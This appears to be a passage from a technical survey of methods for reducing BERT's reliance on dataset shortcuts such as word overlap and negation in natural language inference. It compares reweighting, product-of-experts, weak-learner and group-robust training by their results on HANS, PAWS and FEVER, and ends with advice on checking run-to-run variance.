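Reweighting did best overall, despite being the simplest method. But reweighting and the product lost on entailed pairs much of what they gained on non-entailed ones. On entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the product lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 53.7%. Its overall accuracy on lexical overlap was five points below the untreated model's, so all of its gain on HANS came from the other two shortcuts. Learned-mixin with the penalty helped most on lexical overlap and lost little accuracy on the entailed half, but it hardly improved on subsequences.

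Learned-mixin without the penalty made little difference. BERT may have learned to ignore the bias-only model, as it seems to have done on a reading-comprehension task, where $g$ averaged only 0.13.

Adding data can help at least as much as changing the training objective. Min and colleagues raised BERT's HANS score by about eight points by adding 405 pairs to MNLI, with no loss of MNLI accuracy. Reweighting raised the HANS score by about seven points and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.7 points.

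MNLI accuracy drops because pairs that the bias-only model gets right have little influence on training, so the main model has less to learn from. *Mind the Trade-off* confirmed this for the product of experts by adding the bias-only model back at test time. This restored MNLI accuracy, but performance on HANS became poor again.

### Choosing the two models

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the product independently. Their method, DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), adds the two models' logits instead of multiplying their probabilities, and the softmax turns the sum into the same product. Their experiments are most useful for comparing different bias-only and main models. One bias-only model reads the hypothesis, one adds up the word embeddings of each sentence, and one uses hand-made features such as overlap,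 negation and length. The table shows the main models' accuracy on MNLI:

| Bias-only model used in training | BERT | ESIM | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 78.1% | 72.2% |
| Hypothesis-only | 84.3% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Summed embeddings | 82.1% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Hand-made features | 81.7% | 68.9% | 58.8% |

Weaker main models lost more accuracy. Once the bias-only model accounts for what word matching reveals, the bag-of-words model has little left to learn, while BERT can still use other information.

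A bias-only model that matches the cue better should also help more on HANS, and it did on two of the three shortcuts. He and colleagues report F1, a score that combines how many non-entailed pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it answers "not entailed". With the hand-made features, BERT's F1 on non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 0.4 to 41.2, compared with 23.7 for the hypothesis-only version. On lexical overlap, however, the hypothesis-only version did better (79.8 against 70.9), even though its bias-only model has no access to overlap. This is hard to attribute to the method, and HANS scores vary a great deal between training runs.

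Down-weighting pairs is much safer than deleting them. When He and colleagues removed every pair that the hand-made features classified correctly, BERT's MNLI accuracy dropped to 51.7%. Its F1 on entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 67.2 to 10.0, so the model had apparently learned that high overlap means "not entailed".

No method of this type works if the cue matches the correct label in every training pair. He and colleagues put the name of a label at the front of each SNLI hypothesis. The label was correct in a chosen share of the training pairs and random in the rest, and it was always random in the test set. At a share of 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while DRiFt models lost about five at most. At 100%, the bias-only model is right about every training pair, so the main model's gradient is zero and its answers are random.

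Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the two models together instead of one after the other. They also generalised reweighting, under the name debiased focal loss:

$$L = -(1-b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this loss is Clark and colleagues' reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$, which changes the weights in the worked example from 0.10 and 0.95 to 0.01 and 0.90. Over four runs, BERT's HANS score rose from 61.9% to 69.3% with this loss and to 66.3% with the product. MNLI accuracy fell by at most about half a point.

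A high $\gamma$ can overcorrect. In the example with 100 high-overlap pairs, $\gamma = 2$ reduces entailment's share of the weight to 9%, which rewards the opposite rule. On SNLI, training InferSent with this loss and a hypothesis-only model raised its accuracy on the hard part of the test set from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered its accuracy on the whole test set from 84.2% to 73.5%. This implies that accuracy on the easy part fell from about 92% to about 74%. BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard part and lost only one point on the whole test set.

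The best result was on fact verification. With a claim-only model as the bias-only model, training with the product raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.5% to 66.3%, and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary FEVER data. This task is close to ideal for the method because the claim-only model captures exactly the cue that the test set removes, and the evidence provides plenty of other information.

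### Treating several cues at once

A model that no longer relies on one cue may still rely on others. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a product of experts to correct BERT for hypothesis cues only, its HANS score did not improve (60.4%, against 61.9% without the correction). Adding a second bias-only model, for overlap, to the product raised the HANS score to 68.0% and kept about two thirds of the earlier gain on the hard part of MNLI.

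Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had less success correcting for overlap, hypothesis words and sentence length. Using the product to correct BERT for overlap raised its HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 70.1% on pairs whose hypotheses contain misleading phrases. Reweighting for sentence length lowered the HANS score to 56.9%. Combining all three bias-only models gave HANS scores of 61.5% with the product and 54.6% with reweighting, both worse than no treatment.

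Training three reweighted models, one per cue, and combining their predictions worked better. This ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. However, each prediction takes three times the computation, and some of the gain may have nothing to do with the cues, because ensembles of ordinary models often beat single models too.

### Removing the cue from the representation

Adversarial removal is meant to erase the cue from the main model's representation of the hypothesis. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) uses InferSent, which encodes each sentence separately, as the main model. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the hypothesis encoding alone. Training reverses the sign of this classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the classifier gets better at detecting cues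 while the encoder learns to make them harder to detect.

A companion paper, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derives this objective from a different task: predicting the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. Hypothesis cues are no help there, because the hypothesis and label are already given. Bayes' rule turns the task back into ordinary classification with an extra term:

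$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, assuming that premises and hypotheses are paired at random when the label is unknown. The objective is then to make the label easy to predict from both sentences together and hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

InferSent's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6% on SNLI, but it also fell from 68.0% to 66.3% on the hard part, where a successful mitigation would have raised it. Belinkov and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis encodings. This classifier predicted the label almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so the cues were still in the encodings, even though training had stopped one particular classifier from using them.

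A hypothesis-only classifier reached 63.3% even with a random, untrained encoder, probably because the pretrained word embeddings pass through it. A variant that trains on randomly swapped premises hid the cues better, but accuracy fell to 78.3% on SNLI and 55.6% on its hard subset.

Erasing the cue is also questionable in principle, because a model has to represent the word "nobody" in a hypothesis to compare it with the premise. Reweighting and the product leave that information in place and change only how much the model can lower its training loss by linking the cue to a label. The adversarial method did improve transfer to nine of twelve other datasets, but most gains were under two points, and Belinkov and colleagues tuned the settings separately for nearly every target dataset.

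### Lowering confidence instead of ignoring pairs

Confidence regularisation, introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, tries to avoid the loss of training signal. It starts by training an ordinary model, the teacher. A second model with the same architecture then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities $\hat{p}_k$ after an adjustment that flattens them according to the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, $b_y$:

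$$s_k = \frac{\hat{p}_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j \hat{p}_j^{\,1-b_y}}.$$

Suppose the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). If $b_y = 0.90$, the target becomes about (0.42, 0.30, 0.28). If $b_y = 0.05$, the target barely changes, at about (0.94, 0.04, 0.02). When the cue strongly predicts a pair's label, the main model still learns which answer is most likely, but with much less confidence.

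Over five runs, confidence regularisation raised BERT's HANS score from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. The product reached 69.2% on HANS in the same experiments but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Training on the teacher's unadjusted probabilities gave 64.4% on HANS, so about three of the eight points gained with confidence regularisation came from imitating a teacher, not from adjusting for the cue.

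All of these methods do poorly on duplicate-question detection. A classifier using only overlap features labels almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly, and the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI. This leaves few pairs from which the main model can learn anything else.

| BERT trained on QQP | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
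|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

The product and learned-mixin still got about half of the PAWS non-duplicates wrong, and they missed many more real duplicates on both datasets. Confidence regularisation missed fewer duplicates than those two methods but improved less on the PAWS non-duplicates. Adding data was again more effective. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added to the training set, ordinary BERT reached 71.6% on the remaining PAWS pairs, and confidence regularisation raised that to 77.1%.

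### Improving the worst group

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) needs no bias-only model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of a label with the presence or absence of a negation word. Instead of the average loss over all pairs, training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

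$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of pairs in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and multiplies each pair's gradient by its group's weight. Influence therefore moves between groups as the model improves.

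| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for every group | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Fixed weights made BERT worse on both measures. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, and Sagawa and colleagues think equal weighting overemphasised it at the expense of the other groups. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight again once the model has learned that group.

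Group DRO also needs early stopping. BERT can memorise the whole training set, after which every group's loss is close to zero and the worst group's loss provides no useful signal. When trained to convergence, group DRO scored only 66.4% on the worst group, about the same as ordinary training.

The main requirement is a group label for every training pair, but the labels aren't needed at test time. Negation groups are easy to label because a program can search for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Overlap groups would be just as easy to define, but MNLI has only a few hundred non-entailed pairs with full overlap, so BERT could memorise that group even sooner.

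### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Divergence-based regularisation, which Li and colleagues published in February 2025, penalises a model for changing its prediction when the most influential words disappear. An ordinary BERT model first picks out the three words in each pair with the highest attribution scores. A small bias-only model then predicts the label from those three words, and the more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. The main model's loss is

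$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{masked}}),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Nobody has to list the cue words in advance.

BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Its score also rose from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS and from 77.0% to 78.8% on the hard part of MNLI. These gains are similar to those from confidence regularisation five years earlier. The untreated model's HANS score matches Clark and colleagues' 2019 figure and was probably taken from their work, so the treated and untreated models may have been trained with different set-ups.

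It is also doubtful whether the three words are cues. A word like "not" can score high even in a model that compares the sentences properly, and masking it would penalise that model too. The bias-only model labelled 97% of a sample of MNLI pairs correctly from three words each, far above BERT's accuracy on new pairs with both full sentences as input. Its input consists of encoded representations of the words, and the sample came from MNLI's training set. The most likely explanation is that those representations already contained information about the rest of the pair or its memorised label.

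A study of SNLI from April 2026 reports a very small effect. Mathew calls the method a product of experts, but its formulas never multiply two models' predictions. They reweight each pair by the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its top answer:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\big(\max_k b_k\big)^{1.5} + \epsilon}.$$

This method also differs from Clark and colleagues' reweighting because the weight doesn't depend on whether the top answer is right. In the worked example with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the pair gets the same low weight whichever label is correct. The method therefore also gives low weight to the pairs that most clearly contradict the cue.

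Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, a difference of about 20 test pairs. Agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Mathew gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%, and only the lower one is consistent with 45.0% agreement. If the hypothesis-only model were right on 57.7% of pairs and the main model on 89.1%, both would be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8%. With the lower figure, even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of pairs, so only about four points of the original 49.9% were excess agreement.

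The evidence for setting the exponent to 1.5 is also thin, because the comparison that supposedly identifies it as the best value is a simulation. There are no results for HANS or the hard part of SNLI. On 150 SNLI pairs with both a negation word and high overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six more correct pairs.

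## Changing the training when the cue is unknown

A bias-only model can correct only for a cue that someone has already noticed. The cues in a new dataset are not known in advance, and there may be several. Correcting for one doesn't correct for the others, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found when they corrected BERT's training for hypothesis cues alone.

Some methods therefore replace the hand-made bias-only model with a weak learner, which doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. A weak learner is an ordinary classifier that reads both sentences but is too small, or trained too little, to learn the task well. If cues are easier to learn than the relation between two sentences, it will learn mostly cues. The pairs it confidently gets right are then probably cue-consistent, and those it confidently gets wrong are probably cue-conflicting.

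### Evidence that weak learners pick up cues

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested this assumption with an artificial cue. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The digit encoded the correct label in most of those pairs and a wrong label in the rest. Early in training, BERT labelled nearly every test pair correctly if the digit was right and almost none if it was wrong. This happened even when only 60% of the training digits were right.

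A digit in front of a sentence is much easier to spot than most real cues. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues trained a weak learner on all of the ordinary MNLI training data. They used TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT with about 4 million parameters, which scored 66.9% on the development set. On HANS it got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right but only 0.4% of the non-entailed ones, so it followed the overlap cue even more closely than BERT-base does.

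They then sorted 1,000 training pairs on which TinyBERT was confidently wrong. It predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It predicted "entailment" for 51%, and in most of those the premise and hypothesis had at least five words in common. In one such pair, the premise is that New Kingston has few attractions for visitors, and the hypothesis is that it has many. TinyBERT also seemed to associate words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction, a cue the team had not been looking for.

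### Self-debiasing: a weak learner with little data

Utama and colleagues keep the weak learner weak by giving it very little data. Their method, self-debiasing, has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the main model on a small random sample for several epochs. They used 2,000 pairs and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 pairs and four epochs for QQP.
2. Use this copy to predict the labels of the other training pairs.
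3. Train a fresh main model with reweighting, a product of experts or confidence regularisation, using the weak learner's probabilities in place of a bias-only model's.

The repeated epochs matter because they make the weak learner more confident. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, BERT gave most of its answers a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one-third expected from guessing among three labels. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by nearly uniform ones hardly changes its training, so that weak learner would have had little effect. Three passes over 2,000 pairs made BERT far more confident.

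A weak learner that picks up several cues reduces the influence of more pairs, which leaves less for the main model to learn from. To limit the loss, Utama and colleagues added annealing, which gradually flattens the weak learner's probabilities $b_k$ during training:

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - (1-a)\,\frac{t}{T}.$$

Here $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $a$ is the final exponent, which they set to 0.8. By the end of training, probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) become about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08).

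The table compares BERT-base trained with the weak learner, without annealing, to earlier results. Those results used the same losses but with a bias-only model built to capture overlap.

| Loss | MNLI, overlap known | MNLI, weak learner | HANS, overlap known | HANS, weak learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 81.4% | 69.2% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 80.7% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
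| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 67.7% |

Ordinary training gave 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS. The weak learner therefore raised HANS accuracy about as much as the overlap features did, but with reweighting or the product it lowered MNLI accuracy by about two points more. Annealing raised the product's MNLI score to 81.9% and lowered its HANS score to 66.8%. On fact verification, the three losses raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 63.1% to between 65.3% and 66.1%. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER data barely changed with the product and rose by about two points with the other two losses.

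For duplicate questions, Utama and colleagues report that reweighting with the weak learner raised F1 on the non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9. F1 on duplicates fell from 48.7 to 43.7 in PAWS and from 87.9 to 75.7 in ordinary QQP data. The PAWS figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 37% to about 61%. Answering "not duplicate" every time would score about 69%, so much of the improvement may come from the model giving that answer more often.

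A small random sample could also produce a different weak learner each time. Utama and colleagues trained ten on MNLI, and nine behaved alike, scoring 79–85% on pairs that a simple overlap model gets right and 56–59% on the rest. The tenth learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to notice and fix by drawing another sample.

### A weak learner with few parameters

Sanh and colleagues limit the size of the weak learner instead of its data. They train TinyBERT on the full training set, freeze it, and then train BERT-base in a product of experts with it. In a variant, they add the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.3. They average the results over six runs.

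| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 85.6% | 55.1% |
| Product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 85.3% | 57.9% |

The product raised overall HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, and the variant raised it to 67.9% with a much smaller loss on MNLI. Accuracy on the hard part of MNLI hardly changed, going from 77.0% to 76.5% with the product and to 77.6% with the variant. This is disappointing, given how often the weak learner's confident mistakes involved negation.

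### More training on forgotten pairs

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, leave the loss alone and train on some pairs for longer. They call a pair forgettable if a model labels it correctly at some point in training and incorrectly later, or never labels it correctly at all. The procedure is:

1. Train a weak learner for five epochs and record after each one which pairs it gets right.
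2. Fine-tune BERT on the full training set for three epochs.
3. Fine-tune it for three more epochs on the forgettable pairs only, with a lower learning rate.

Their best weak learner for MNLI was a bag-of-words model with 64.0% accuracy, which gave 63,390 forgettable pairs, or 16% of the training set. These pairs tend to conflict with the known cues. In MNLI as a whole, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, and 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. Among the forgettable pairs, the entailed ones share fewer words than the rest, and only 9.9% of contradictions contain such a word.

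| Training data for BERT-base | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 84.4% | 62.9% | 90.9% | 34.5% | 86.1% | 57.7% |
| Then forgettable pairs | 83.1% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 48.8% | 87.1% | 61.0% |

Extra training on 63,390 random MNLI pairs gave only 63.6% on HANS, so the choice of pairs matters. But part of the gain comes from a change of threshold. Ordinary BERT could already separate many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones if it predicted "entailment" only when it gave that label a very high probability. After the second round of training, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best.

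The second round also did not help on Naik and colleagues' stress tests, Adversarial NLI or the hard part of MNLI. Rajaee and colleagues later found that this kind of training helped only a little with entailed pairs that share few words.

### Upweighting the mistakes of a first run

The simplest of these methods comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the set $E$ of training pairs that this model gets wrong, and trains a final model with extra weight on those pairs:

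$$L = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on pair $i$. For MNLI, both models were BERT. The first trained for two epochs, and $\lambda$ was 6.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on Sagawa and colleagues' six negation groups rather than on HANS. Accuracy on the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, had reached 77.7% on the worst group and 81.4% on average.

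The set of mistakes contained 67% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of all training pairs. These figures imply that the first model got about 30% of the training data wrong. With $\lambda = 6$, those pairs would account for over 70% of the second model's training, though very few of them are neutral negations. This probably explains much of the loss in average accuracy.

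### How weak should the weak learner be?

Sanh and colleagues repeated their MNLI experiment with weak learners of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model did better on the non-entailed half of HANS, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly at first and then steeply. With the largest weak learner, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of MNLI. Always answering "not entailed" would do about as well on HANS, and random guessing would do better on MNLI.

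The product's gradient explains how this can happen. When training starts, the gradient is −0.01 for a pair whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 under the weak learner, and −0.99 for a pair whose correct label has a probability of 0.01. One confident mistake therefore counts as much as 99 confident successes. A small weak learner's mistakes are mostly pairs where a cue misleads. A large one has learned part of the task itself, so learning the same thing does little to reduce the main model's loss. The main model then trains mainly on pairs where a sensible reading gave the wrong answer.

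A weak learner can also be too weak to change the training, because its probabilities are nearly uniform. If it can't represent a cue well, its mistakes won't reveal that cue. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suspected this was why their bag-of-words model hadn't helped on the hard part of MNLI. When they took the forgettable pairs from a hypothesis-only model instead, BERT's score on that part rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. But choosing a hypothesis-only model means guessing that the cue is in the hypothesis, so the cue is no longer really unknown.

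### Mislabelled pairs among the mistakes

A weak learner's prediction also differs from the recorded label when that label is wrong. Giving extra weight to its mistakes then gives extra weight to annotation errors. This problem gets worse as the weak learner improves. For example, suppose 500 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 have wrong labels, and the weak learner has not memorised those labels. When it misclassifies a pair, it predicts each of the two wrong answers equally often.

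| Weak learner's accuracy on correctly labelled pairs | Its mistakes on those pairs | Mislabelled pairs it disagrees with | Share of all disagreements that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2,850 | 425 | 13% |
| 90% | 950 | 475 | 33% |
| 97% | 285 | about 493 | 63% |

Experiments on MNLI are consistent with this. Sanh and colleagues found that TinyBERT's most confident mistakes fall in the hard-to-learn region of dataset cartography, where mislabelled pairs also collect. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a new BERT on only the 17,748 pairs that an earlier BERT had forgotten or never learned. It scored 49.6% on MNLI, compared with 74.7% for a model trained on the same number of random pairs. On HANS it scored 37.9%, which is below chance. Wrong labels could cause this, but so could correctly labelled pairs in which the usual cues suggest the wrong label. Training on only the 63,390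 pairs from the bag-of-words model reduced MNLI accuracy less, to 68.2% from 79.9% with random pairs.

Methods for handling noisy labels in ordinary training may not work when a model is trained in two stages. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) cites evidence that a standard correction to the loss doesn't help two-stage methods.

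Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested the effect by changing 5% of the training labels. On MNLI, *Just Train Twice* fell to 36.9%, but ordinary training also fell, from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise. On a dataset of online comments with only two labels, ordinary training fell to 44.3%, which is worse than guessing. Something besides the 5% noise was probably wrong in these runs, so they are weak evidence about which method handles noise best.

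### Choosing the settings without knowing the cue

All these methods have settings, such as the size of the sample or the weight on mistakes. Choosing them by accuracy on ordinary data usually favours settings that leave the model relying on the cue. Liu and colleagues tuned *Just Train Twice* on a validation set with group labels, which require knowing the cue. When they instead tuned it for average accuracy on two image datasets, accuracy on the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on one and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the other. Ordinary training tuned with the group labels did better, at 72.6% and 47.2%. A small number of group labels can be enough. On one dataset, about 120 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set.

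Utama and colleagues avoided this requirement. They chose a weak learner that was 60–70% accurate on training pairs it hadn't seen and gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. Checking these conditions doesn't require HANS or any other challenge set. But the right accuracy range must depend on how much of a dataset a model can solve using its cues, and the overcorrection on QQP suggests that one rule won't suit every task.

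### Results from 2025 and 2026

Korakakis and colleagues also proposed a new method, InterpoLL, which mixes the representations of two pairs. TinyBERT first divides the training set into pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on a pair $x_i$ that TinyBERT got right, the method picks a random pair $x_j$ with the same label that TinyBERT got wrong, and uses

$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,\, 0.5),$$

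where $f$ is the main model's encoder. The label stays the same, but any cue in $x_i$ becomes fainter. Unlike reweighting, this keeps every pair in use at full weight. The table gives averages over five runs of BERT-base.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 87.1% | 62.3% | 89.3% | 52.5% |
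| Weak learner in a product | 83.8% | 71.8% | 85.6% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 53.2% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% | 68.7% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

These are among the best results for BERT-base without a named cue, and training took five hours instead of four. About half of the gain on HANS may come from mixing in general, because mixup, an older method that mixes random examples and their labels, reached 69.3%. InterpoLL's HANS accuracy barely changed with the size of the weak learner, staying between 74.8% and 75.6% from TinyBERT to BERT-large. Using the weak learner only to choose which pairs to mix is probably safer than training the main model against the weak learner's probabilities. But the scores don't separate the two halves of HANS, so some of the gain could come from answering "entailment" less often.

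A re-test from November 2026 is much less favourable to the older methods. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained BERT-base on MNLI three times with each method. The entailed column below is calculated from the other two HANS scores.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7% | 82.8% | 33.8% | 58.3% |
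| Product, weak learner | 82.5% | 90.3% | 29.3% | 59.8% |
| Product, overlap features | 83.3% | 81.1% | 58.5% | 69.8% |

The product of experts worked about as well as it had in 2019 when the cue was known, so the set-up could produce a gain. When the cue was unknown, improvements on non-entailed pairs came with similar losses on entailed ones. The difference from the 71.8% that Korakakis and colleagues report is too large to ignore. Tuning may explain some of it, since Alavi kept $\lambda$ at 6 for *Just Train Twice*, the value chosen earlier for negation groups. Chance may also explain some, since a product of experts in *UNMASK* had a standard deviation of 19 points across three runs on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. Until someone reconciles these results, gains look less dependable when the cue is unknown than when it is known.

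Alavi also tried to name the cue automatically. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared MNLI pairs that were easy for BERT with pairs that were hard for it and, with help from word counts, listed the differences. It mostly listed differences in style and complexity, and never word overlap. The word counts covered one sentence at a time, so they couldn't reveal overlap. *UNMASK* did find overlap, using a different language model to write checks that compared the two sentences.

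Training BERT on rewrites aimed at the proposed differences raised its HANS score to 62.8%. In a control that skipped the search and used twelve general kinds of rewrite, BERT scored 64.7% on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was unchanged at 84.5%. Two of the twelve instructions were to increase and to decrease word overlap, so the control was not fully independent of the cue.

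## Judging whether a mitigation worked

The conflicting results for *Just Train Twice* suggest that a single HANS score is weak evidence that a mitigation worked. The score can also rise because of a lucky run, a new tendency to answer "not entailed", or settings tuned on HANS itself. The checks below help to tell these explanations apart.

### Repeat the training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and in the order of the training pairs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, but their results on HANS were much less similar.

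| Test pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
| HANS, overlap, entailed | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |
| One template: subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |

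Suppose a treatment has no effect, and someone trains one model with it and one without. The treated model will still score at least 20 points higher on the non-entailed overlap pairs about one time in eight.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the runs that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

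A bigger test set doesn't help much. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of an accuracy score into two parts. If $C_i$ is 1 when a run gets pair $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ pairs

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j).$$

A model's score varies between runs because its predictions on some pairs flip between right and wrong, either independently or together. A larger test set reduces the variation from independent flips, but not from pairs that flip together if the new pairs resemble the old ones. Over ten runs, BERT's overall HANS score had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, while independent flips alone would have given 0.10. Nearly all the variation comes from pairs that flip together, so more runs are needed to estimate the score reliably.

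With $n$ runs of each model and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

*Mind the Trade-off* gives standard deviations over five runs, which is enough to check its gains. With so few runs, a gain of less than about 2.5 standard errors could easily be chance.

| Method | Test | Untreated | Treated | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
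|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularisation | HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 8.0 | 11 |
| Product of experts | HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | HANS | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Product of experts | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 64.9 ± 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

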